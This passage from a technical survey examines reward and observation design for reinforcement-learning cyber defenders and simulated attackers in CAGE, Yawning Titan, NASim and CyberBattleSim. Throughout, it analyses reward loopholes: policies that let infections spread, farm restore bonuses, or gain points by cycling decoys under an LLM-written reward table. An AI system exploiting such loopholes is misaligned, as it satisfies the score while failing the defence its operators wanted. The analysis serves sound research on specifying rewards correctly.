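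This threshold rewards waiting. Suppose the attacker compromises one new node per step. Blue then needs one restore per step to keep the number of compromised nodes steady, whether at 0 or 15. By waiting until 15 nodes are compromised, blue avoids the penalties for the first 15 restores and collects half a point each time, for a total gain of 22.5 points. Blue normally acts after red in each step, so it can remove the sixteenth infection before it incurs a penalty. The best policy with these numbers leaves nearly a third of the network under the attacker's control.

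The reward for doing nothing also discourages scanning. In the versions of Yawning Titan where blue cannot see every infection, it finds the hidden ones by scanning, but each time it scans, it gives up the half point it could have earned by doing nothing.

The penalty for isolating a node equals that for seven restores, and the penalty for adding a deceptive node is almost as large as that for six. A defender trained with these penalties should rarely take either action, whereas a CAGE 2 defender can place decoys without penalty on quiet turns. Blue receives the isolation penalty once, and the listed values include no penalty for keeping the node isolated and no reward for reconnecting it. They therefore give a defender that isolates a node early no reason to reconnect it, although one of the omitted terms might.

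The reward subtracts 0.5 points for reducing a node's vulnerability and adds four times the reduction. King and colleagues used upgrades that lower vulnerability by 0.2, which would earn a net 0.3 points each. This is slightly less than the reward for doing nothing, so an upgrade is worthwhile only if it prevents later infections. In their own Yawning Titan experiments, actions had no penalty. Upgrading a node was then always better than doing nothing, and they removed the option to do nothing. Leaving out the penalty may be harmless in an experiment about network layouts, but a defender trained this way learns to change something on every turn, which few organisations would tolerate.

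Bates and colleagues call the published reward magnitudes arbitrary and found no clear justification for them. For their experiments, they built a simplified version that subtracts 1 point for every compromised node, starting with the first, and replaces the reward for doing nothing with a penalty of 0.1. They then compared agents trained on this version with agents trained on much simpler rewards.

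Another option is to make each new infection add a larger penalty than the last. Andrew and colleagues raised the total penalty for compromised nodes to the power of 1.5. If each node has a base penalty of 1, the first infection adds 1 point and the tenth adds 4.6, so restoring a node becomes more valuable as the attack spreads. They said they chose the exponent because it helped an agent learn, so it isn't a judgement about how much worse ten infections are than one.

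Designers can also attach points to the end of the game. Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards* includes a penalty for losing and a bonus for lasting until the final step, and sets both to zero unless the experimenter changes them. A zero penalty for losing is dangerous in a game that stops when the attacker wins. A defender with 20 infected nodes that it cannot clean loses 20 points per step, or 1,200 over the next 60 steps. It would score higher by letting the attacker win at once.

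### Charging for users' lost work

CAGE 4 measures disruption through its simulated users. Blue loses points when a user cannot work on their own machine, cannot reach a service, or reaches a compromised one, and when red carries out an Impact. A restore makes a machine unavailable for five steps, so any work its user attempts in that time fails. Blue also loses points for blocking traffic if this stops a user from reaching a service they need.

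This design needs no separate weight to balance attacks against downtime on the same machine, because failed work brings the same penalty whether red has damaged the machine or blue has taken it offline. The penalty for a repair also depends on where and when it happens. If a user in Operational Zone A attempts local work in two of the five steps that a restore takes, the defender loses 2 points during the first phase of the mission and 20 during the second, when that zone is critical, according to the tables in TTCP's description of the challenge. The penalty for red's Impact in the zone also rises from 1 to 10, so the best time for a repair is just before the second phase begins. However, the defender's documented observation includes the current phase but not the time left in it.

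The reward depends heavily on how the simulated users behave. The defender receives no penalty for lost work when it takes down a machine that nobody is using, or when an intruder watches without disturbing anyone. *CyGym* (2025) has a similar design but uses positive rewards. Its defender earns points for each completed workload, and resetting a device cancels its work and keeps it busy for a random number of steps.

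TTCP's description states that its tables show all of the rewards, but Rice and colleagues found another penalty in the code. The simulator deducts 1 point for every Restore command, which the code's documentation calls a flat penalty for the host's downtime. Blue also loses points when that downtime makes users' work fail, so it can lose points twice for the same disruption.

The extra penalty accounts for 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, a published defender that uses a graph network. It also accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points that separate KEEP from H-MARL Expert, the other defender the study examined, so most of the gap comes from how many times each one sends Restore.

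The simulator discards any command sent to an agent that is still busy with its previous action, but it still deducts the point for a discarded Restore. Both defenders normally check whether they are busy before sending a command. When Rice and colleagues turned off this check in H-MARL Expert, its average score fell by 146 points per episode, although the actions carried out on the network were identical at every step. A penalty on a command can therefore change the score without any change in the defence. Deducting the point only when a Restore starts would avoid this.

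These charges can also change whether a tactic appears to help or hurt. Rice and colleagues added a simple rule that sent extra Restore commands to machines with an intruder. With KEEP, the rule reduced other losses by 24.0 points per episode but added 36.9 in charges, so it seemed harmful. When the rule waited until agents were free, it reduced other losses by 37.5 points and added 25.0 in charges. Recording each part of the reward separately makes such effects easy to find, but CybORG's built-in function for doing so fails with an error.

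### When shutting everything down wins

If the reward penalizes only intrusions, the defender's best policy is to disconnect every machine. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) gives this as the reason for also penalizing defensive measures. The type of penalty matters as much as its size.

Take a network of ten machines where each compromised machine costs 1 point per step. An ordinary defence leaves an average of 0.5 machines compromised, and its repairs keep an average of 0.2 machines offline. The alternative is to disconnect all ten machines at the start, before the attacker gets in. The undiscounted totals are:

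| Reward | Steps | Ordinary defence | Disconnect everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise only | 100 | −50 | 0 |
| Also 10 points per disconnection, paid once | 100 | −50 | −100 |
| Also 10 points per disconnection, paid once | 500 | −250 | −100 |
| Also 0.2 points per offline machine per step | 100 | −54 | −200 |
| Also 0.2 points per offline machine per step | 500 | −270 | −1,000 |

If the reward has no penalty for lost availability, the defender scores highest by disconnecting every machine. A one-off penalty prevents this in a short episode but not in a long one, because the defender is penalised once and then avoids every later intrusion. A penalty for each step offline grows at the same rate as the losses from intrusions, so the ordinary defence scores highest at either length. In this example, the penalty must exceed about 0.05 points per machine per step.

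The discount factor can hide the weakness of the one-off charge. Over 500 steps at γ = 0.99, the discounted future losses from ordinary defence total only about 50 points, so the agent keeps the network open. At γ = 0.999 they total about 197, so the agent shuts the network down.

No single penalty for disconnecting machines suits every attack. With the 0.2-point penalty, if a stronger attacker held an average of four machines, the ordinary defence would lose 404 points over 100 steps, while disconnecting everything would lose only 200. Disconnecting everything may then be the correct decision, and Andrew and colleagues remark that it is sometimes the best option. The designer has to decide how bad an attack must be to justify it, and set the penalty to match.

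Before training, a designer can calculate such totals for policies that nobody would want, to check that they score worse than good ones. In CAGE 2, a defender that restored a machine at every step would lose at least 100 points in a 100-step episode, while the best contest entries lost between about 11 and 20. The Yawning Titan values fail a similar check, because a defender on 50 nodes that ignores the first 15 infections scores better than one that removes each infection as it appears.

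## Observations and rewards for the attacker

Some researchers train simulated attackers to automate penetration testing, the use of authorised attacks to find a network's weaknesses before criminals do. Others train them to give defenders a tougher opponent than a fixed script. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) compares the two kinds of opponent. In 1,000 episodes against the defender that won the CAGE 2 contest, the scripted B-line and Meander attackers had a success rate of zero at disrupting the operational server. An attacker trained against that defender on the same network disrupted the server in 66% of steps.

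An attacker knows which machines it controls but must find out what else exists, whereas a defender has an inventory of its network and must infer where the intruder is. The attacker's observation should therefore start almost empty and grow. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, for example, the agent observes only the networks, hosts, services, data and firewall blocks it has found so far, and which hosts it controls.

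### Observations that grow

CyGIL (Li, Fayad and Taylor, 2021) is a cyber gym that runs real commands on virtual machines. The attacker's observation is a table of discovered facts. One row covers the whole network, with entries such as whether the agent has found the organisation's domain name. Each remaining row describes one host in ten categories, including its operating system, the accounts found on it and the agent's level of access. Most entries are 0 or 1, and a few are counts. CyGIL keeps names and addresses in a separate database and fills them in when the agent chooses an action. Otherwise, a changed username or a single different digit in an address might confuse a trained agent.

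The number of rows in the table can reveal how many hosts the network has. If the table had one row per host, an agent that received ten rows and had found three hosts would know that seven more existed. A real intruder wouldn't know that, and a policy could learn to keep searching until every row was full. Li and colleagues suggest either including enough rows for the largest network the agent might meet or returning only what the latest action revealed. They prefer the second option, although the agent then needs some form of memory.

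They also give a formula for the number of possible observations:

$$S_{ob} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{N} n^{C_n}\right)^{M_r}, \qquad \sum_{n=2}^{N} C_n = M_c$$

The table has M_r rows and M_c columns, C_n is the number of columns whose entries can take n values, and N is the largest number of values in any column. Suppose the table has ten rows and ten columns, with yes-or-no entries in eight columns and counts with four possible values in the other two. Each row can then have 2⁸ × 4² = 4,096 different contents, so there are 4,096¹⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, possible tables. Replacing the two counts with yes-or-no entries divides this number by about a million. Doubling the number of rows instead squares the original number, to about 1.8 × 10⁷². The formula counts some tables that could never occur, such as one with a host the agent controls but hasn't found. It is still a useful guide to which columns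 to simplify.

NASim, the Network Attack Simulator, is more abstract. Its reference pages describe the observation as either a flat vector or a matrix, partial by default. But according to NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* page, the agent still has the address of every host, because the developers included the addresses in its list of actions to keep the number of actions fixed. The agent therefore skips some of the discovery a real tester would have to do. According to the change log on PyPI's *A simple and fast simulator for remote network pen-testing* page, an agent also could not distinguish the initial observation from some later ones until December 2020, when the developers added an error flag to separate them.

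*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) adapts NASim and adds an emulator. Its observation has one vector for each host found so far and keeps earlier findings. It also renumbers hosts and subnets at random in every episode so that an agent can't memorise addresses. However, a scan that finds nothing new leaves the observation unchanged, so an agent without memory can't tell that it has already tried the scan. In a short trial on the emulator, repeating actions happened to help. Some actions failed for no obvious reason, and because the observation stayed the same, the agent tried them again until they worked. The agent could also get stuck repeating an action that never works.

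Janisch and colleagues also compared a padded flat neural network, which had room for 30 hosts and 77,294 weights, with one that applied the same 4,684 weights to any number of hosts. They did about equally well on the kinds of computer network used in training, but the smaller model did better on new layouts and sizes, averaged over six runs. This agrees with the results for defenders.

CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, represents a network as a graph of nodes. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) divides the attacker's observation into what the last step revealed and what the agent has learned over the whole episode. *Knowledge-Informed Auto-Penetration Testing Based on Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine* (Li, Dai and Yan, 2024) lists the entries in one version of this observation. Each property of a node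 is 0 for "no", 1 for "yes" or 2 for "unknown", so the agent can distinguish a missing service from one it never checked for. Credentials need an entry for every combination of node, port and credential. With ten nodes, ten properties, five ports and five credentials, the observation vector has 362 entries, 250 of them for credentials.

Researchers often use much shorter CyberBattleSim encodings, with only tens of numbers. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* argues that these encodings often give the agent facts about the whole network that it should have to discover.

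| Simulator | Contents of the observation | Keeps earlier findings? | Reveals the number of hosts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyGIL | One network row and one row per host | Yes | Not if there are spare rows |
| NASim | Vector or matrix of host features | No | Yes, through the list of actions |
| NASimEmu | One vector per discovered host | Yes | No |
| CyberBattleSim | Results of the last step and facts from the whole episode | Yes | Depends on the encoding |

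Action masks can leak information too. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026), a much faster redesign of NASim, masks actions against undiscovered hosts and masks exploits that don't match a host's software. A software mask is fair only if it uses what the agent has already identified. If it used the host's true configuration, the agent could infer the host's software from its permitted actions without scanning for it.

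### Paying for progress

The usual attacker reward adds the value of new assets and subtracts costs:

$$r_t = V_t - c(a_t) - D\,d_t + B\,e_t$$

V_t is the value of whatever the agent gained in this step, and c(a_t) is the cost of its action. D is a penalty for when the defender detects the agent (d_t = 1), and B is a bonus for completing the goal (e_t = 1). The values should reflect what the network's owner most wants to protect. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) gives an example from CyberBattleSim in which a domain controller, a server that manages a network's accounts, is worth 100 points.

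Many designs leave out some of these terms. In the CyGIL experiments, the agent lost 1 point per action for each implant (a program it controlled on a compromised machine) that carried it out, except that the action that reached the goal earned 99. In the easier of two tasks, the agent learned a four-step solution with one implant. It lost 1 point on each of the first three steps and earned 99 on the last, for a total of 96. Li and colleagues kept the reward this simple partly so that their own ideas about how to attack wouldn't influence the agent.

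Simon and colleagues reward the attacker for discovering each new host and for gaining full control of a sensitive one, and they subtract a penalty for each action. Their simulator generates networks with different numbers of sensitive hosts, so the highest possible total reward also varies. If each sensitive host is worth 100 points, the highest total is about 200 for a network with two sensitive hosts and about 1,000 for a network with ten. Networks with more sensitive hosts would then dominate training, so they divide every reward by the highest possible total for that network.

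NASimJax doesn't model detection. Suppose an attacker gains 10 points for compromising a host, each action subtracts 1 point, and each detection subtracts a penalty of D points. A noisy method succeeds 60% of the time and is detected 10% of the time, while a quiet one succeeds 40% of the time and is detected 2% of the time. The noisy method earns 5 − 0.1D points on average and the quiet one 3 − 0.02D, so the agent should use the noisy method unless D exceeds 25. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to avoid detection unless the defender's response lowers its reward. A defender trained only against such agents would get little practice at spotting stealthy attacks.

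Penalties for mistakes can do more harm than good. In CyberBattleSim, most combinations of action, node, port and credential are impossible. Kunz and colleagues replaced each impossible choice with a random valid action and tried three ways of scoring it, with no defender present:

| Reward for an impossible choice | Attacker's score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| Whatever the random replacement earned | 283 |
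| 0 | 359 |

The penalised agent learned to use only actions that were always possible, so it never tried to connect to another machine and never spread. If one combination in 50 works and earns 10 points, and each failure loses 1 point, a random attempt is worth 0.2 − 0.98 = −0.78 points on average, compared with +0.2 without the penalty. The agent can therefore stop trying before it finds a combination that works. Kunz and colleagues report a single score for each treatment, so the difference between 283 and 359 may be partly luck, but the score of 0 has a clear cause.

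### Lingering and finishing

A reward for access can apply once per host or at every step. Suppose an attacker controls three hosts 20 steps into a 100-step episode, and completing its goal would earn 50 points and end the episode. If the attacker earned 1 point for each host when it took it, it gains nothing more by waiting and should finish now. If it earns 1 point per host at every step, it can collect 240 points over the remaining 80 steps and still earn the 50 by completing the goal on the last one.

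A larger bonus doesn't solve this if the agent weighs all rewards equally, because the bonus will still be there at the end. With a discount factor γ and w points per step from access, finishing at once is better only if

$$B > \frac{w}{1-\gamma}$$

*CyGym* rewards its attacker according to the current state of each compromised device, which favours lasting control. That suits a simulated spy, but a penetration tester should reach the target and stop. If keeping control earns w = 3 points per step and the discount factor is γ = 0.99, the bonus for reaching the target must exceed 300 points to make stopping worth more than keeping control indefinitely.

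Deciding when to stop is hard because a real attacker doesn't know how many valuable hosts there are. Ending the episode when the agent takes the last one would use information that no attacker has, so NASimEmu leaves the decision to the agent. One of its training scenarios has no valuable hosts, so the agent's best response is to quit as soon as it recognises the scenario. Janisch and colleagues' agents could not do this, and the researchers stopped every episode after 20 steps.

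### Rewarding stages and avoiding obstacles

When the goal is many steps away, an agent may never reach it by chance. A reward machine breaks the task into stages, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. In the simpler of two machines that Li and colleagues built for CyberBattleSim, the agent goes through these stages:

1. It finds new credentials, which earns nothing yet.
2. It uses them to connect to a new node, which also earns nothing.
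3. It gains administrator control of that node. This earns 1 point, or 10 if it completes the overall goal. If the goal isn't complete, the machine returns to stage 2 when unused credentials remain and to stage 1 when they don't.

An agent that took four nodes this way and completed its goal with the last would earn 13 points. It earns nothing more for holding a node, so it has no incentive to stay there. The machine also selects a separate Q-network for each stage, which gives the agent a simple memory of its progress. Li and colleagues found that this agent learned more efficiently than agents without the machine, and that a more detailed machine, with an extra stage for discovering nodes, worked even better.

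The drawback is that the designer's idea of a normal attack becomes part of the reward. Under these rules, an agent would earn nothing for taking over a node without first finding new credentials. If the purpose is to test a network, that unexpected route may be the most useful thing the agent could find.

Potteiger and colleagues use a related structure, a reward behaviour tree, which can track progress on several hosts at once. Their comparison is the best evidence here that rewarding stages matters. The attacker trained with such a tree disrupted the CAGE 2 server in 66% of steps, compared with 3% for an attacker trained on the defender's penalties with the sign reversed. Against KEEP, the graph-based defender, neither attacker succeeded on the original task. When both could also flood services and use a stealthier exploit, the tree-trained attacker disrupted the server in 63% of steps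 and the other in 15%.

The researchers kept the best of four training runs for each attacker, so these figures come from good runs rather than typical ones. Both reward functions give a reward for disrupting the server, which suggests that the tree's intermediate rewards account for the difference in results. Including the stage reached in the policy's input added little. Without that information, the tree-trained attacker still reached 65% against the contest winner on the original task.

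A reward can also reflect obstacles. *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing* (Gangupantulu, Cody and colleagues, 2021) borrows the military idea of terrain and treats firewalls as obstacles an attacker would rather avoid. The agent moves through an attack graph, a map of possible attack steps, with 955 vertices built from a network of 122 hosts. One version subtracts up to 1.6 points from the reward for passing a firewall, depending on the service the firewall blocks. Another leaves the reward unchanged and makes the step less likely to succeed.

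The two versions treat the same firewall very differently. The agent earned an average of 3.6 points per move in the original graph, so a typical move would still be profitable after losing 1.6. In the other version, a step that normally succeeds 90% of the time can drop to 0.18%, or about one success in 556 attempts. Both versions led the agent to avoid a firewall on its original route:

| Version | Moves | Total reward |
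|---|---|---|
| No terrain | 62 | 221 |
| Firewall penalty in the reward | 91 | 179 |
| Firewall lowers the chance of success | 85 | 237 |

The last total is higher than the first even though the route became harder. Gangupantulu and colleagues expected this because most moves earn points and the agent made more of them. But a reward that increases with the length of the route may also encourage detours unrelated to firewalls. A small penalty per move would help separate the two effects.

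### Zero-sum and separate rewards

In a zero-sum design, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. This saves writing a second reward, and in theory a defender that plays such a game perfectly can guarantee itself a minimum average score against any attacker with the same actions. However, every term in the defender's reward gets negated. CAGE 2 deducts a point when the defender restores a machine, so a strictly zero-sum attacker would gain a point each time and could learn to provoke needless restorations. A defender trained against it would learn to avoid them, which is useful if real attackers want to cause disruption but less so if they want to steal data quietly. Potteiger and colleagues leave the restore term out of their attacker's reward.

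In a zero-sum game, the attacker's penalties also become rewards for the defender. If the attacker loses a point for every scan, the defender gains one and may learn to keep the attacker scanning instead of stopping it.

Kunz and colleagues started from CyberBattleSim's attacker reward and gave the defender the negative of that reward. They added a 5,000-point penalty for letting the network's availability fall below 60%, since the defender could otherwise win by shutting everything down. They point out that if the attacker is weak, the defender earns a nearly perfect score without doing anything.

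This happened when they trained the two together. The attacker scored 6 and the defender −6, but the same attacker also scored only 6 with no defender present, so its low score was not evidence of a good defence. During training, the defender kept breaking the availability limit, which ended the episode before the attacker could get far enough to learn. When the researchers kept the penalty but let the episode continue, the attacker scored 96 against the defender and 310 alone. Another of their comparisons lists 118 for what appears to be the same attacker alone, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Testing each agent without its opponent, as they did, is an easy way to catch this problem.

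*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, from October 2025, is also presented as a zero-sum study. An attacker tries to break into one of 10 to 15 ports on a host by sending it at least 300 requests, while a defender can limit traffic, set traps or close ports. These are the rewards:

| Attacker | Points | Defender | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful exploit | +100 | Successful defence | +100 |
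| Hitting a trap | −80 | Closing a port | −40 |
| Changing address | −8 | Limiting a port | −12 |
| Cancelling an exploit | −4 | Limiting an address | −8 |
| Exploit attempt | −0.25 | Blocking a normal request | −8 |
| Scan | −0.125 | Setting a trap | −4 |

The study states that each side's reward is the negative of the other's, but its two reward lists don't follow that rule. If they did, closing a port would earn the attacker 40 points. This makes it unclear which game the agents played, so the results are weak evidence about zero-sum training in particular.

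The defender dominated throughout. Attackers almost never won with the default traps and won more often without them. Requiring 400 requests reduced their success further and slowed their learning, because the large reward became rarer. Extra rewards for partial progress made learning faster and steadier but could also change the strategy the agent learned.

The study attributes the defender's success mainly to its traps and its view of past traffic, but the attacker's reward may be just as important. If each attempt adds one request, 300 attempts deduct 75 of the 100 points for success, and 400 deduct all of them. The attacker's discount factor is 0.95. If each attempt also takes one step, a reward 300 steps away has a weight of about 0.0000002, so the best policy is not to attack at all.

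The three-bin observations also make the attacker's task harder, because the attacker knows only roughly how far an exploit has progressed. Changing address resets this progress to zero, so the attacker can't tell exactly how much it would lose.

The attacker's reward doesn't have to be the exact opposite of the defender's. In *CyGym*, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains from each device, but the attacker is also penalized for its own actions. The defender also earns points for completed workloads, which gives it a reason to keep machines running even when the attacker is weak.

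An attacker trained with a separately written reward can also give a defender useful practice. When Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against the tree-trained attacker with both extra actions, along with B-line and Meander, its average score against that attacker improved from −894.1 to −39.7. Its score against B-line fell slightly, from −14.9 to −21.2. KEEP was trained and tested against the same learned attacker, so a new attacker trained against the improved defender might still get past it.

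## Adding guidance to a reward

A reward can score every outcome sensibly and still be hard to learn from. In CAGE 2, a decoy placed in the second step may protect the operational server in the twentieth, but no reward in between connects the two. With 145 actions available at each step, an untrained agent finds such connections mostly by luck. Designers therefore often add terms that reward progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the shaping term, but the designer still wants a policy that does well on R alone.

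A policy can earn a high reward from the added guidance and still do badly at the original task. Klassen (2016) describes the best-known case in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In the 1990s, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent gained points for riding towards the goal and lost none for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

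A bonus for cleaning up can create the same kind of loop in network defence. In CAGE 2, the defender loses 0.1 points for each step that the attacker has root access to a user machine, and 1 point for each restore. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 2 points for each restore that removes an intruder. If the attacker needs two steps to regain root access and the defender restores the machine in the third, each cycle earns −0.1 − 1 + 2 = 0.9 points, and 33 cycles earn 29.7. A defender that kept the attacker out with decoys would earn 0, so the bonus favours the defender that repeatedly restores the machine. Without the bonus, that defender would lose 36.3 points and the one using decoys would lose none.

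In this example, the loop no longer yields a net gain once the bonus falls below 1.1 points, but a smaller bonus can still change the best policy. A bonus of 0.9 points cuts the net penalty for a successful restore from 1 point to 0.1, so the defender has reason to interrupt a user to remove an infection that would have lasted only two steps.

### A shaping term that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids both problems. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for better states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

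$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains points when it reaches a better state and loses them when it falls back to a worse one. Suppose a clean machine has potential 0, an infected one has potential −2, and γ is 0.99. The agent then loses 1.98 points when the machine is infected, gains 0.02 for each further step it stays infected, and gains 2 when it is cleaned. If the machine stays infected for one extra step, the discounted total is −1.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.99² × 2 = 0. The agent is therefore rewarded immediately for cleaning the machine, but gains nothing by letting it be infected and cleaning it again.

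The same cancellation happens on any path. Over three steps, with Φ₀ to Φ₃ for the potentials of the states along the way, the shaping terms add up to

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over N steps, the sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

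In a task that never ends, the term with γᴺ shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. Shaping therefore preserves a five-point lead of one policy over another, even if the designer chose the potentials badly.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other shaping term that depends only on the state, the action and the next state is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that other forms can still be safe when the designer knows more about the environment.

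Shaping with a potential Φ does not guarantee faster learning. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora that, in Q-learning with a table of values, this shaping is equivalent to setting the initial estimated value of every action in state s to Φ(s). The potential acts as a first guess about how good each state is, which saves time unless the guess is bad and the agent has to unlearn it. The equivalence is not exact for neural networks. Müller and Kudenko, also cited in the review, found in 2025 that adding the same constant to every state's potential changed how much shaping helped, although in theory it should make no difference.

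### The last step of an episode

Most network-defence episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. With a discount factor of 0.99, 74% of the final potential remains after 30 steps, 61% after 50 and 36.6% after 100. The agent's actions influence which state it ends in, so this remainder unintentionally rewards finishing in a high-potential state.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small counterexample. One action ends the episode in a state with potential 10 and gives a reward of 100. Another ends it in a state with potential 1,000 and gives no reward. The starting state has potential 0, so the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

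The remedy is to treat the potential as zero in whichever state the episode happens to stop. The same state can keep its ordinary potential when it occurs earlier in an episode. Applied to the infected user machine in the final step of a CAGE 2 episode, the correction has this effect:

| Reward in the final step | Restore the machine | Leave it infected |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | −0.1 |
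| Shaped, final potential kept | +1 | −0.08 |
| Shaped, final potential set to zero | +1 | +1.9 |

Under the original reward, a restore this late loses more points than it saves. Shaping without the correction makes restoring the better choice, and the correction brings back the original gap of 0.9 points in favor of leaving the machine infected. Leaving it infected earns a net 1.9 points because the agent gets back the 2 points it lost when the infection began. A designer who wants machines cleaned before the episode ends should put that into the original reward, where other people can see it.

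### Potentials computed from observations

The 1999 theorem assumes that the potential is a function of the state. The same state can produce different alerts, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover a potential computed from alerts.

The cancellation still works, however, since it only requires each potential to appear twice with opposite signs. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, used this to prove a more general result for episodes that end. The potential may depend on any variables at all, provided that the expected value of

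$$\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N - \Phi_t$$

does not depend on the action at step t. An observation-based potential meets this condition if the designer sets the last one to zero, because the defender receives its observation before it acts. If the last potential stays in place, the condition will usually fail.

Even when the condition is met, the guidance is only as accurate as the sensors. Suppose a false alarm lowers a healthy machine's potential from 0 to −2 and clears one step later. The agent loses 1.98 points, then gains 2 for whatever it was doing when the alarm cleared. If it was restoring the machine, it is rewarded for a useless interruption. A missed intrusion produces no guidance. These errors do not change which policy is best, but they make it harder to find.

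In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues base the potential on the belief state instead, for agents that plan ahead under partial observability. With the numbers from the earlier example, an alert that raised the probability of compromise to 61% would give the machine a potential of −1.22 rather than −2. A later alert or a period without alerts would then change the potential gradually.

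### Changing the scale of the reward

The first systematic tests of reward changes in CAGE 2 used none of this theory. For *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute retrained the contest-winning defender with seven rewards, 15 times each for 75,000 episodes. They recorded the original reward alongside the altered one and used it to score every agent. These are the average scores over 100 steps:

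| Reward used in training | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only the larger penalties multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| +0.1 for each step without a penalty | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| +1 for each step without a penalty | −15.8 | −17.2 |
| Original plus a curiosity bonus | −18.1 | −19.0 |

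Dividing every penalty by ten made the defender far worse against Meander. The change does not affect the ranking of policies, so the cause must lie in the learning process. The researchers suggest that the smaller rewards gave too weak a signal. PPO's objective also includes a fixed bonus for varied behaviour, which may have had more influence once the penalties shrank. The defender trained with smaller penalties lost about 0.5 points per step after step 30, compared with 0.16 for the original. It could have been leaving several user machines infected or restoring a machine every other step, and the total score does not show which.

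The bonuses for quiet steps change the ranking of policies. Under the original reward, restoring a user machine increases the total reward only if it prevents more than ten steps of root access. This threshold falls to 5.5 steps if every quiet step earns 0.1 points, and to about 1.8 if it earns 1 point. Even so, scores barely changed. Perhaps the threshold seldom affects a good CAGE 2 defender's choices, because the defender stops most intrusions before they reach root access.

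The curiosity bonus rewarded the agent for reaching observations that a second neural network had failed to predict. Agents trained with it scored slightly worse and less consistently. Earlier contest entries had benefited from curiosity, and the researchers suspect that bug fixes and better decoy placement had since made it redundant. The bonus could also encourage a defender to let an attack develop, because an intrusion is harder to predict than a quiet computer network, but nobody measured whether this happened.

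Forbes and colleagues propose making such bonuses safer by giving them as usual and then subtracting their whole discounted sum in the last step, so the agent gains nothing from them overall. The method works for bonuses that do not depend on the agent's future actions. In two small grid worlds it stopped agents from settling on a worse policy, but those tests did not involve computer networks.

The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from the August 2022 version of the CAGE 2 code, which had faulty penalties that Emerson and colleagues later corrected.

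Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, changed both the scale and the sign of the CAGE 2 reward. They recorded the worst reward that a random policy received in 100,000 steps, which was −13.1, and stretched the range from there to zero over the interval from −2.5 to 2.5:

$$r_{\text{new}} = 5 \times \frac{r + 13.1}{13.1} - 2.5 \approx 0.38\,r + 2.5$$

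The agent now receives 2.5 points for a step without penalties and about −1.3 for a step in which the attacker disrupts the operational server. Tholl and colleagues argue that this separates good actions from bad ones more clearly. But it shrinks every difference between two outcomes to 38% of its former size, so any benefit would have to come from how the algorithm handles positive numbers. In episodes of fixed length, the added 2.5 points per step raise every policy's total equally and cannot change how the policies rank. In a game that can end early, they would reward the agent for prolonging it.

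Their experiment cannot show whether the new reward scale helped, because they also recoded the observations, removed the decoys and added actions for patching and isolating machines. Over ten runs, PPO learned about equally well in the original and modified environments, which shows that PPO can learn with all the changes combined. Measuring the effect of the new scale would have required separate runs with only the reward changed.

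### Rewards written by a language model

Mukherjee and colleagues asked a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to rewrite Cyberwheel's reward tables for a network of 15 hosts. The defender could deploy a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The baseline table, written with expert advice, subtracts 20 points for a decoy and none for doing nothing. When the researchers asked for a "proactive" defender, the model added 20 points for each decoy and subtracted 5 for doing nothing. They then asked for a version that still penalized decoys, and the model set the penalty at 5 points.

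Under the first proactive table, a defender can gain points by repeatedly deploying and removing decoys. Deploying a decoy earns an immediate 20 points and removing it loses 10, so each pair of actions gains 10. Deploying more and more decoys without removing any earns even more. In both cases, the agent earns the points even if the decoys are nowhere near the attacker.

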